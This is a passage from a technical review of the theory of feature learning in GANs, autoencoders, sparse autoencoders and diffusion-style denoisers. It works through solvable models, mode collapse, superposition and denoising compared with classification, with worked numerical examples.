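$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_\ell\left(\Lambda_\ell - \tilde\Lambda_\ell + \alpha\tilde\Lambda_\ell\right) \;\le\; \tau\overline{\eta^2} \;<\; \min_\ell \Lambda_\ell .$$

Here $\tilde\Lambda_\ell$ is the strength the generator gives to feature $\ell$, and $\overline{\eta^2}$ averages the squared noise variances of the real and generated data. In their runs the generator had the correct strengths, so the first two terms cancel. With $\alpha = 0.04/0.2 = 0.2$, the left side is $\tfrac12 \times 0.2 \times 5 = 0.5$. The right side is 3, the strength of the weaker feature.

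In *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, Bond and Doğan (2026) restate the condition for one feature at a time. With matching strengths and equal noise, a feature can be learned and stably recovered if

$$\tau\eta^2 < \Lambda_\ell < \frac{2\tau^2\eta^2}{\tilde\tau},$$

where $\tilde\tau$ is the generator's learning rate. The table applies both versions to the three noise levels that Wang and colleagues tried.

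| Noise variance $\eta$ | $\tau\eta^2$ (must be at least 0.5 and below 3) | Range of strengths | Result for strengths 5 and 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 8 | Both learned |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 2 | Training oscillates |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 to 32 | Only the stronger feature learned |

Too little noise can keep training from settling. In this model, noise turns the discriminator away from a feature once the generator has copied it. The generator's movement along the discriminator's direction counteracts this effect. For the stronger feature, this movement contributes $0.04 \times 5 = 0.2$ to the stability calculation. The damping from noise is $2\tau^2\eta^2$, which is 0.32 when the noise variance is 2 but only 0.08 when it is 1. At 0.08 the damping is too weak, and the two networks keep changing in response to each other. Practitioners had already found that adding noise can stabilise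 the training of deeper GANs, and Wang and colleagues offer this mechanism as an explanation.

Whether this GAN learns a feature therefore depends on the feature's strength relative to the noise, measured on a scale set by the learning rates. At a noise variance of 4, a discriminator learning rate below about 0.19 would bring the weaker feature above the threshold. At a noise variance of 1, reducing the generator's rate from 0.04 to 0.016 would make recovery stable. The same data can yield one feature, two features or endless oscillation, depending on how the GAN is trained.

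### Mode collapse as a lost feature

The run with a noise variance of 4 is a simple case of mode collapse. The discriminator's overlap with the weaker feature changes at a rate of $0.2 \times (3 - 3.2) = -0.04$, so any small initial overlap fades. The discriminator never uses the feature, so the generator gets no signal to copy it. If the weaker feature were the slant of handwritten digits, the generated digits would lack the variation in slant found in real digits, even though training used every real example.

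Mode collapse more often refers to missing clusters, as when a generator never draws a 7. A missing direction is a different failure, but both omit variation present in the data.

Generative models without a discriminator can also collapse, losing variation. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) examines continuous normalising flows, which turn noise into data by moving it along a learned velocity field. In its experiments, low-rank weights caused the collapse, and the number of collapsed clusters varied linearly with the weights' stable rank, a measure of how many directions they effectively use. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) derives a similar loss of diversity for a two-layer denoising autoencoder.

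### Discriminators with several directions

In the four-stage run, the generator learns features one at a time because the discriminator has only a single direction. In *Exploring the Precise Dynamics of Single-Layer GAN Models*, when Bond and Doğan (2024) gave the discriminator as many directions as there were features, the generator could learn them all at once.

They tested this on MNIST digits with 36 features. After one pass through the data, the generator trained against the larger discriminator had learned good versions of all 36. With a single-direction discriminator, half of the generator's directions were still noise after five passes. In a test with 16 features, they measured the angles between the learned subspace and the one found by PCA. The reported distance was 2.46 for the larger discriminator, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 35 degrees, and 3.17 for the single-direction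 one, or about 45 degrees.

A larger discriminator changes the speed and order of learning but doesn't remove the threshold. The range given above for each feature, with its lower limit of $\tau\eta^2$, comes from a model with several discriminator directions.

### Classes that neither network is told about

The data in these models had no classes, but Bond and Doğan added them in their 2026 paper. Each example belongs to a class $\ell$, chosen with probability $\pi_\ell$, and each class has its own feature mean $m_\ell$ and covariance $\Sigma_\ell$. Neither network receives the class label.

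The discriminator squares its projections, so its average score depends on the data only through averages of squares and products. For the features, these averages form one matrix, the second moment:

$$\bar\Lambda = \sum_\ell \pi_\ell\left(\Sigma_\ell + m_\ell m_\ell^\top\right).$$

Bond and Doğan prove that, in the high-dimensional limit, the overlaps depend on the classes only through $\bar\Lambda$, the sum of the variation within classes and the differences between class averages. Training therefore proceeds the same way on two datasets with the same $\bar\Lambda$, even if one has sharply separated classes and the other has none.

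They checked this with three datasets that shared a second moment, with strengths 1 and 3. One had two classes with identical means, another had four classes with different means and correlations, and the last was a single Gaussian without classes. In 1,500 dimensions, the average overlap curves differed by at most 0.0039, well within the variation between runs.

In the two-axis example from Esser and colleagues, the axis that separates the classes has a strength of 2, half of it from the gap between the class averages, and the uninformative axis has a strength of 3. If these were the two features in Bond and Doğan's model, a GAN with a threshold of 2.5 would learn only the uninformative axis. With a threshold of 1.5 it would learn both, but it would learn the class axis only because the unlabelled gap between classes adds to its strength, exactly as any other variation of the same size would.

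Classes can also make weak features learnable together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 0.2 within a class, and the class averages are $+0.7$ on both features for one class and $-0.7$ on both for the other. Each feature then has a strength of $0.2 + 0.49 = 0.69$, below the threshold of 0.8 in the successful run above. But because the two features rise and fall together, the direction halfway between them has a strength of $0.2 + 0.98 = 1.18$. Bond and Doğan prove that learning starts along such a combined direction even when each feature is too weak on its own. In this example the combined direction also separates the classes, though the GAN cannot represent that fact.

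The real data determine whether learning starts, but a generator with the wrong strengths can still spoil the result. In the run with a noise variance of 2, the stability condition would fail if the generator gave the stronger feature a strength below 4.25 instead of 5. Tests on images gave some evidence that these strengths matter. With 64 features on MNIST, Bond and Doğan estimated the generator's strengths separately for each digit class, so labels influenced the generator's design, although the discriminator never received them. After 120,000 steps, the distance from a PCA subspace of held-out images was 0.90, compared with 1.03 for equal strengths with the same total. The advantage is modest, and several runs had not settled by then.

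### The connection with PCA

PCA also selects features by variance, and the earlier paper *Understanding GANs* (Feizi, Farnia and colleagues, 2017) proves an exact connection for Gaussian data and a linear generator that receives $r$ random numbers. The generator that minimises the squared Wasserstein distance reproduces the $r$ directions of greatest variance, as PCA does. This distance is the smallest average squared distance at which real examples can be paired with generated ones.

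A linear generator with $r$ inputs can produce points only in an $r$-dimensional subspace. The closest point in that subspace to a real example is the example's projection, so the average squared distance between real and generated points can't be smaller than the variance outside the subspace. This variance is smallest when the subspace is spanned by the $r$ directions of greatest variance. A linear autoencoder minimises the same quantity without a discriminator.

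For Gaussian data, the best discriminator in this game is a quadratic function, so restricting the discriminator to quadratics loses nothing. *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs* (2018) reaches the same PCA solution by a different argument, which also relies on the fact that only second moments matter.

These theorems describe the best solution, which training may not reach. In one formulation that Feizi and colleagues analysed, if the generator had fewer inputs than the data had dimensions, gradient training could never move it out of the subspace where it started. They also trained ordinary neural-network GANs on 100,000 examples of 32-dimensional Gaussian data. Some runs oscillated, others settled on poor solutions, and the error was usually still not close to zero after 20,000 passes through the data. PCA has no such failures, and too much variance never makes it lose a direction. In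 the solvable GAN, the upper limit on a direction's strength comes from the competition between the two networks rather than from the data.

### What richer discriminators can detect

How much a discriminator can detect depends on the functions it can compute. Wang and colleagues, like Bond and Doğan, solved GANs with linear generators and quadratic discriminators. Bond and Doğan point out that a discriminator sensitive to higher moments could separate datasets with the same second moment.

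In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) describe many GANs as training the generator until every function available to the discriminator has the same average on real and generated data. They prove that the two distributions must then be identical if weighted sums of these functions can approximate every bounded continuous function. Single ReLU units meet this condition if the discriminator can choose any weights and offset, but polynomials of a fixed degree do not.

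In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used eight tight clusters spaced evenly around a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. The average square of each coordinate is almost exactly 1 and the average product of the two is 0, as in a round Gaussian cloud with variance 1, so a purely quadratic discriminator could not tell the clusters from the cloud. Their discriminator had four hidden layers of ReLU units, and the trained generator's samples were nearly indistinguishable from the real ones. However, the generator had eight components built in, so training only had to place and shape them.

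More flexible discriminators aren't always better. When the data were a single Gaussian cloud, a quadratic discriminator led to a better generator than a network with 500 hidden units. Single ReLU units can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but their average outputs may differ only slightly even when the distributions are far apart. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) addresses this weakness for mixtures of Gaussian clusters by constructing a family of one-hidden-layer discriminators for which a small difference in average output guarantees that the distributions are close. A generator therefore can't drop a substantial cluster without a measurable penalty.

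Farnia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *GAT-GMM*, showed that a small addition to a quadratic discriminator can make unlabelled clusters learnable. For two clusters centred at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, their discriminator can take the form

$$D(x) = \tfrac12 x^\top A x + \log\frac{\cosh(b^\top x)}{\cosh(b'^\top x)} ,$$

where training adjusts $A$, $b$ and $b'$. The logarithmic term responds to the shape of the data as well as to their variance. For example, a variable that is always $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability has the same variance as a standard Gaussian, but the average of $\log\cosh$ is 0.43 for the first and 0.37 for the second. Farnia and colleagues prove that if the clusters are far enough apart along a known direction, and the generator is restricted to similarly separated clusters, the only stationary point of the generator's training objective is the true pair of clusters.

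In 20 dimensions, their GAN had an error of 0.0061, compared with 0.0062 for expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting such mixtures. The best of the ordinary neural-network GANs they tried had an error of 0.023, and two of the others showed mode collapse under many training settings. In a harder test with 100 dimensions, the errors were 0.862 for their GAN, 0.860 for expectation-maximisation and 6.08 for the best ordinary GAN. Their GAN needed no labels, but its designers had built the assumption of two clusters into both the generator and the discriminator.

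## Which features reconstruction selects

An autoencoder trains against a fixed target rather than a competing network. In the simplest case, we can derive which feature it learns in a few lines of algebra.

### One linear unit finds the direction of greatest variance

Take an autoencoder whose code is a single number. The encoder projects a centred example $x$ onto a weight vector $w$, and the decoder multiplies the result by the same vector, so the reconstruction is $w(w^\top x)$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data, the average squared error is

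$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - w w^\top x\rVert^2 = \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma - 2\,w^\top\Sigma w + \lVert w\rVert^2\, w^\top\Sigma w .$$

Write $w = r e$, where $r$ is the length of $w$ and $e$ is a direction of length 1, and let $s = e^\top\Sigma e$ be the variance of the data along $e$. Then

$$L = \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma - s\,(2r^2 - r^4).$$

The bracket is largest at $r = 1$, where it equals 1. The error is then $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma - s$, the total variance minus the variance along $e$, so the best $e$ is the direction of greatest variance, the leading principal component. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) prove this for any data distribution, including a finite training set, in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*. The proof uses no labels, and the data enter only through $\Sigma$, so two datasets with the same covariance lead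 to the same feature, however their classes are arranged.

Suppose the first of two coordinates is centred at $-0.5$ for one class and $+0.5$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. The second coordinate has a variance of 4 and the same distribution in both classes. A threshold at zero on the first coordinate separates the classes almost perfectly, but that coordinate's variance is only $0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26$. As in the earlier two-class example, the autoencoder keeps the uninformative coordinate, because dropping the first coordinate gives an error of 0.26 and dropping the second would give an error of 4.

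Recording the first coordinate in units ten times smaller raises its variance to 26, so the autoencoder keeps it instead, even though its information about the class hasn't changed. How far variance and class information diverge in real images has to be measured.

When data form clusters, a single linear unit can also miss the main direction within each cluster. Esser and colleagues give the example of body measurements from three penguin species, where the main direction of the pooled data differs from the main direction within each species. One unit can find only the pooled direction. Their tensorised autoencoder runs several autoencoders in parallel and learns which of them should encode each example. At the optimum of the linear version, each example goes to exactly one autoencoder, which learns the principal directions of its cluster. Training needs no labels, but the designer has to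 choose the number of clusters.

### Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first

The optimum leaves open the order in which a network learns its features, which matters if training stops early. Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders*, worked out this order for large linear autoencoders that encode and decode with the same weights. When the code has many more numbers than the input, each principal direction develops independently of the others. Let $a$ be the factor by which the network multiplies the data along one direction, so that 0 means the direction is missing from the reconstruction and 1 means it is perfect. Then

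$$\frac{da}{dt} = 4s\,a(1-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)e^{-4st}},$$

where $s$ is again the variance along the direction and $\rho$ is the starting value, the same for all directions. While $a$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the variance, because errors along a high-variance direction are larger and contribute more to the gradient.

If both factors start at 0.01, then by the formula the factor for the second coordinate in the example above, which has a variance of 4, exceeds 0.999 after one unit of time. The factor for the class coordinate, which has a variance of 0.26, is still below 0.03. It reaches one half only at 4.4 units, while the second coordinate's factor does so at 0.29. The code here has room for both coordinates, and the network eventually learns both, so the order in which it learns them comes from gradient descent and not from limited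 space.

Large initial weights can reverse the order when the code is narrow. In the one-unit error above, the bracket $2r^2 - r^4$ turns negative once $r^2$ exceeds 2. The reconstruction then overshoots so far that its error is larger than that of a blank output, and the error is worst along the directions with the most variance. Golikov and colleagues prove that weights with an initial squared length above 2 first turn towards low-variance directions. Usually they shrink and turn back. But if the training data don't vary in most directions, the weights can get stuck there, producing features that do not respond to the training data. At an initial squared length of 5, this happens when more than 80% of directions have no variance, as with Gaussian data that have over five times as many dimensions as examples.

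Deep nonlinear autoencoders can learn features in a similar order. In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) trained them on 16-by-16 grids from the Ising model, a model of magnets in which neighbouring spins tend to align. Each pixel is a spin with the value 0 or 1. The networks first learned the magnetisation, the overall balance of up and down spins, and later the smaller patterns that determine a grid's energy.

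Most networks with a one-number code ended with a squared error of about 0.1 per pixel. Filling each grid with its own average gives the same error, and filling every grid with the average of the whole dataset gives 0.25. The grid average therefore accounts for about 60% of the variance, and a single unit captured little else, however wide the surrounding layers were. With codes of 8 or 64 numbers, the shallower networks also reproduced finer detail. The deepest networks, with 16 layers on each side of the code, often stalled at 0.25 when the learning rate was high, so they had not learned even the grid average.

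### A factor that the covariance does not show

A nonlinear activation does not guarantee that an autoencoder learns more than PCA. *Nonlinear Multiple Response Regression and Learning of Latent Spaces* (2025) gives a method for fitting a linear encoder when the decoder is an unknown nonlinear function, and proves that for Gaussian data the method finds the same subspace as PCA. PCA already uses the covariance, which completely describes centred Gaussian data. Nonlinearity can help only if the data have structure that the covariance does not capture.

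Conde Mendes and colleagues built such data. Each example is

$$x = \lambda u + S(\nu v + z),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two fixed directions, $z$ is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in every direction, and $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are random numbers with mean zero. The matrix $S$ shrinks the data along $v$ until their variance there is also 1. If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are uncorrelated, the covariance is

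$$\Sigma = I + \mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]\,uu^\top .$$

The factor along $u$ produces extra variance, so PCA finds it. PCA misses the factor along $v$ because $v$ has the same variance as any direction of pure noise. The solvable GANs with quadratic discriminators would miss it too, since they also respond only to second moments.

The two factors can still depend on each other. Conde Mendes and colleagues define the correlation exponent $k^*$ as the smallest whole number $k$ for which $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^k\nu]$ is not zero. An exponent of 1 means ordinary correlation, which PCA can use. In their main example, $\lambda$ has a standard normal distribution, and $\nu$ is $+\sqrt2$ when $|\lambda|$ is above 0.67 and $-\sqrt2$ otherwise. For each value of $\nu$, the distribution of $\lambda$ is symmetric around zero, so $\mathbb{E}[\lambda\nu] = 0$. But large values of $\lambda^2$ occur with positive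 $\nu$, so $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2\nu] \approx 1.21$ and the exponent is 2.

### How one nonlinear unit finds it

Now put an activation function $\phi$ into the one-unit autoencoder, so that the reconstruction is $w\,\phi(w^\top x)$, and fix the length of $w$ at 1. With $p = w^\top x$, the error becomes

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(p)^2 - 2p\,\phi(p)\right].$$

For a linear unit, the last bracket is $-p^2$, so only the variance of the projection matters. For a ReLU, it is $-p^2$ when $p$ is positive and zero otherwise, so the error also depends on whether the projections are skewed towards large positive values. Tilting $w$ from $u$ towards $v$ skews them this way. Examples with a large positive $\lambda$ also have a positive $\nu$, so the tilt increases their projections. It also raises the projections of examples with a large negative $\lambda$, but a ReLU outputs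 zero for most of these with or without the tilt.

Training starts from a random $w$, whose overlaps with the two directions, $m_u = w^\top u$ and $m_v = w^\top v$, are both tiny. With an exponent of 2 and a suitable activation, they initially follow

$$\frac{dm_u}{dt} \approx c_1 m_u, \qquad \frac{dm_v}{dt} \approx c_2 m_u^2,$$

where $c_1$ is positive and $c_2$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2\nu]$. In 10,000 dimensions both overlaps start at around 0.01. The overlap with the visible factor grows exponentially, and once it reaches 0.3, the push towards the hidden factor is 900 times stronger than at the start. Conde Mendes and colleagues prove that both overlaps then reach a size that does not shrink with the dimension $d$, in a time proportional to $\log d$. With an exponent of 3, the push is proportional to $m_u^3$ instead. The visible factor thus leads training to the hidden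 one. When the two factors are independent, earlier work had found that recovering the hidden one takes far more data.

The result depends on the activation function:

| Activation function | Finds the visible factor | Finds the hidden factor, exponent 2 | Finds the hidden factor, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | No | No |
| Quadratic | No | No | No |
| ReLU | Yes | Yes | Can fail |
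| tanh | Yes | Can fail | Yes |
| ELU, Swish, sigmoid, GELU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The failures follow from the formula for the error. Tanh is antisymmetric, so the bracket has the same value for $p$ and $-p$, and the error does not depend on how lopsided the projections are. Lopsidedness may be the only evidence of the hidden factor when the exponent is 2, while an exponent of 3 can leave fourth-order evidence, involving three powers of $\lambda$ and one of $\nu$. The ReLU's bracket equals $-\tfrac12(p^2 + p|p|)$. The first term measures variance and the second lopsidedness, so the bracket has no fourth-order term. A quadratic unit adds $p^4$ to the error, which penalises high variance and turns $w$ away from even the visible factor.

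"Can fail" means that Conde Mendes and colleagues found some distributions of $\lambda$ and $\nu$, such as $\nu = \lambda^3 - 3\lambda$ for the ReLU, for which the unit misses the hidden factor. The unit may still succeed on other distributions with the same exponent. The nonlinear units' successes hold when $w$ has length 1, but they can disappear when $w$ is much longer. For activations with a kink, such as the ReLU, the theorem strictly covers only smooth approximations.

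The researchers also trained the units on finite samples in 2,000 dimensions, using the example with an exponent of 2. ReLU, ELU, Swish, sigmoid and GELU units all found both factors, but the linear and tanh units found only the visible one. The units that found both factors all needed more examples to find the visible one than the linear unit did.

### Lower error with a worse representation

The linear unit also had the lowest reconstruction error on both training and test data. This was inevitable because every unit in the comparison reconstructs $x$ as a point on the line through $w$, and the linear unit outputs the projection of $x$ onto that line, which is the line's closest point to $x$.

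Conde Mendes and colleagues then labelled each example by the sign of its projection onto $v$, and predicted the label from the sign of its projection onto the learned $w$. The linear unit's predictions were no better than chance, while the units that had found the hidden factor did substantially better. Among those units, ReLU had a higher test error than ELU but classified better when there was enough data. Choosing the model by validation loss, a common practice, would have meant choosing the linear unit, which had no information about this label. For a label that depended on the visible factor, however, the linear unit would have been a good choice.

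It is unclear how far this conflict extends beyond a single unit. It arises because every reconstruction lies on a straight line. A decoder with several nonlinear layers can bend that line into a curve, and on curved data it may achieve both a lower error than PCA and a more useful code. A single unit also has to mix the two factors into one number. The theorem about the overlaps covers only the early part of training, after which the outcome depends on the details of the data and the activation.

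Das, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes*, point out that most theory of autoencoders treats nonlinearity and compression separately. They analyse an autoencoder that compresses each input to a single number, with wide nonlinear layers on both sides. Over a fixed training time, the gap between its error and that of an infinitely wide network shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ hidden units. This makes the error easier to predict, but it is still unknown which features a nonlinear bottleneck learns in general.

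### Bottleneck size and sparse data

A larger code lets a linear autoencoder keep more principal components, but this does not always help when the inputs are noisy. Esser and colleagues analyse a linear denoising autoencoder trained on fewer examples than the data have dimensions. Each direction added to the code reduces the signal lost on test data but lets through more noise. Adding a direction twice as strong as the training noise cuts the lost share of its squared signal from 100% to 4%, but adding a direction half as strong as the noise cuts it only to 64%. The best code may therefore leave out weak directions.

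Nonlinearity changes the count if the data are sparse, meaning that few of their variables are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied an autoencoder that compresses $n$ input variables into $m$ numbers and reconstructs them through a ReLU:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The linear version keeps the same features however sparse the data are. The ReLU version behaves like the linear one on dense data, but it represents more variables as sparsity rises. The variables' directions in the code then overlap, which is called superposition.

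Two variables can share one code number, $h = x_1 - x_2$. The outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ are exactly right when only one variable is active and wrong when both are. Suppose each is active 5% of the time, independently, with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sharing then gives an average squared error of 0.0008. Keeping one variable and replacing the other with its average gives 0.016, about 19 times as much. If both are always active, sharing gives an error of 0.33, while replacing one with its average gives only 0.083.

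A network trained on reconstruction keeps the variables whose absence would cause the most error. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained a network to compress 32 variables, each zero 95% of the time, into 8 numbers. The loss gave each variable 90% of the weight of the one before. The network represented 22 variables well and dropped the 10 with the lowest weights, instead of representing all 32 a little worse.

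A network can drop variables that matter as much as those it keeps. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, used 10,000 variables with identical statistics, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, the variables split into a group with substantial weights and a group with weights near zero. Since the variables' statistics were identical, the split must have come from the random initial weights or the random training samples.

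Guo and colleagues explain the split by comparing two costs. Leaving out a variable costs the same at any width, while representing it costs interference from the other active variables, which shrinks as the code gets wider. With $\bar E$ active variables out of $n$, the network should start to represent all of them at a width of about

$$m^* \sim \bar E\,\log\frac{n}{\bar E},$$

up to a constant factor. For 50 out of 10,000, the expression gives 265. When some variables are active more often than others, the network represents the frequent ones first and needs a larger width to include them all. For rare variables of similar size, frequency is nearly proportional to variance, so this is much the same preference as in PCA. Sparsity mainly changes how many variables fit.

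### Penalties on the weights and on the code

Training often adds a penalty on large weights, which can remove features that the code has room for. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, added $\gamma$ times the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights to the total squared error. Let $Q_i$ be the sum of squares of the training data along principal direction $i$. At the optimum, a direction that the code retains comes back multiplied by

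$$1 - \frac{\gamma}{Q_i} \quad\text{if } Q_i > \gamma, \qquad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With 100 examples from the two-coordinate data above, the sums of squares are about 400 for the uninformative coordinate and 26 for the one that separates the classes. Although a code of two numbers could hold both, a penalty of $\gamma = 40$ shrinks the uninformative coordinate by only 10% and deletes the class coordinate.

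In sparse ReLU autoencoders, weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, also affects how many variables the code represents. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained networks on 1,000 variables of unequal frequency with codes of 10 to 100 numbers. With strong decay, the networks represented roughly as many variables as the code had numbers, mostly the frequent ones. With weak decay, or a reversed version that pushed each variable's weights towards length 1, they represented nearly all the variables, using overlapping directions. The data and code width were the same in both cases, so the training method alone determined whether the networks represented the rare variables.

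A sparse autoencoder penalises activity in the code, in the hope that each code entry will match one underlying variable. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that this can work when the data are so sparse that two variables are almost never active at once. With less sparse data, features can shrink or vanish from the code.

Training may also miss the best solution. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 fits on artificial data with known features, some of which occurred only when others did. In the two-feature case, the optimum of the objective merges such nested features into one. None of the fits merged them, and none recovered the full set of true features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical learned direction had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true direction, and the learned codes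 had about ten times as many active entries as the true codes.

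## Denoising and classification compared on the same data

Song and colleagues compared classifiers, autoencoders and GANs by experiment, while the solvable models each covered one kind of network. In *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2024) both analysed and trained two similar networks on the same data, one to predict a class label and the other to remove noise.

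### A class patch and a noise patch

Each example has two patches of $d$ numbers each. The class patch determines the label and is one of two fixed, perpendicular vectors of equal length, $\mu_1$ or $\mu_{-1}$. The noise patch $\xi$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$. It differs in every example and carries no information about the label.

In both networks, each unit projects a patch onto its weights $w$ and squares the result. The classifier adds up the squares, counting half of its units positively and half negatively, and the sign of the total gives the predicted class. The denoiser receives a noisy copy of the example and predicts the noise that the training procedure added. For a patch $x$ and $m$ units, its output is

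$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \langle w_r, x\rangle^2\, w_r .$$

The added noise changes throughout training, whereas the noise patch is a permanent part of its example.

The signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt d},$$

compares the length of the class patch with the typical length of the noise patch. ("Signal" here means the class patch, not the information that a feature adds about a target.) What the networks learn depends on $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The factor $n$ appears because each class vector recurs in about half of the examples, while each noise patch occurs only once. With 30 examples, 1,000 dimensions, a noise variance of 1 and class vectors of length 5, $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is $25/1{,}000$ and $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 0.75.

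### Exponential and linear growth

Let $p = \langle w, x\rangle$ be the overlap between a unit's weights $w$ and a clean patch $x$. Training starts from small random weights, and the network learns a patch as a unit's overlap with it grows.

The classifier's output contains the squared overlap $p^2$, whose slope is $2p$. Each training update to an overlap is therefore proportional to the overlap itself, so the overlap grows exponentially. In Han and colleagues' equations, the growth rate is proportional to $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/2$ for a class vector and to $\lVert\xi\rVert^2/n$ for a noise patch, so their ratio is $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2/2$. When $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 6.75, this ratio is about 3.4, and a class overlap grows more than 2,000-fold in the time a noise overlap takes to grow tenfold. When $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 0.75, a class overlap grows only 13-fold in the time a noise overlap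 takes to grow 1,000-fold.

The patch with the larger overlap soon predicts the training labels, and the growth of both overlaps then slows. This feature competition is severe because the overlaps grow exponentially, so a modest difference in their growth rates leaves one patch almost completely dominant.

The denoiser's squared error falls when its output correlates with the added noise $\epsilon$. If the noisy patch is $\alpha x + \beta\epsilon$, a unit's projection is $\alpha p + \beta g$, where $g = \langle w, \epsilon\rangle$ has mean zero and variance $\lVert w\rVert^2$. On average, the unit contributes

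$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\alpha p + \beta g)^2 g\right] = 2\alpha\beta\,\lVert w\rVert^2\, p$$

to the correlation. This expression is linear in $p$, so its slope is the same for small and large overlaps. While the weights stay close to their initial length, each training step adds about the same amount to an overlap. That amount is of order $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ for a class vector and $\lVert\xi\rVert^2/n$ for a noise patch. Once this growth outweighs the random starting values, the ratio between the overlaps is of order $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. At 6.75, the denoiser therefore learns the class patch several times more strongly than the noise patch, instead of thousands of times.

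Han and colleagues prove both outcomes for very high dimensions. The classifier reaches a low training loss with negligible noise overlaps when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is above a certain constant, and with negligible class overlaps when it is below a smaller constant. For the denoiser, they prove that the training path contains a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and that the ratio of the overlaps there is of order $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. A stationary point need not be a minimum, so the theorem does not show that the best possible denoiser has this ratio.

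The proof also requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^7m^5$. For the 30 examples and 20 units used in the experiments below, that is about $7\times10^{16}$. The experiments used 1,000 dimensions, so they test whether the same behaviour appears far outside the theorem's conditions.

### Synthetic data and noisy digits

With $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ at 0.75, the classifier's overlaps with the noise grew much larger than its overlap with the class patch within about 20 steps. It labelled all 30 training examples correctly, but only about half of 3,000 new ones, which is no better than guessing. At 6.75 it learned the class patch and labelled both sets perfectly. Han and colleagues also tried three values in between. At 3, the classifier learned both patches about equally, so a classifier can learn both too, though only near the crossover between learning mostly noise and learning mostly the class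 patch.

The denoiser learned both patches in every setting. Its overlaps grew linearly while the loss barely changed, then exponentially as the loss fell, and finally levelled off with a ratio of the predicted order. The linear analysis thus describes only early training, but the balance established then lasted.

To test real images, Han and colleagues attached a noise patch of the same size to each of 100 MNIST digits, 50 zeros and 50 ones. When they multiplied the digit's pixel values by 0.1, the classifier learned mainly the noise and its test accuracy stayed near 50%. When they multiplied them by 0.5, it learned mainly the digit and reached nearly 100%. The denoiser learned the digit and the noise to a similar degree in both cases, and images reconstructed from its output showed both. The classifier and denoiser still differed in this way at the lower brightness when the dataset included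 all ten digits, with ten images of each.

### Reusable features and memorised examples

These results seem to show that denoising teaches a network about parts of the data that a classifier ignores, though the noise patch is an odd example of such a part. In Song and colleagues' images, the right digit was irrelevant to the label, but the shape of an 8 recurred in many images, so a feature that detected it was useful for new ones. Noise patches never recur, and in 1,000 dimensions a new one is nearly at right angles to all the old ones, so a unit aligned with a training patch will barely respond to it. Han and colleagues call the classifier's version of this behaviour "noise memorization" in an appendix heading.

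The equation for the denoiser supports the same conclusion. Because the useful correlation is linear in the overlap, its sum over the training set depends only on the overlap with the average noise patch, $\bar\xi = \frac1n\sum_i \xi_i$. The true average is zero, so the denoiser moves towards the noise patches only because the sample average differs from zero by chance, and this difference shrinks as the sample grows. With 3,000 examples instead of 30, the low setting of 0.75 would become 75, and the denoiser too would learn mostly the class patch.

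The squared units contribute to this. The best guess at the noise added to a Gaussian patch is proportional to the noisy patch, so it changes sign when the patch does. A squared projection gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, so this network cannot represent that general rule. A network with other units could learn how much the noise patch varies without storing any particular patch. The theorem is good evidence that one feature crowds out another more in classification than in denoising, but weak evidence that denoisers learn reusable label-independent features.

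Denoisers with more capacity can memorise entire examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed a two-layer denoiser with ReLU units in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*. If it has at least as many units as training examples, and the examples point in sufficiently different directions, its loss has a local minimum where each example is stored in one unit's weights and the weights of any remaining units are zero. When they trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the weights looked like those faces. After training on 10,000 faces, the weights captured statistics that the images shared. If the data has both common and rare clusters, the same network can generalise on the common clusters and memorise the rare ones.

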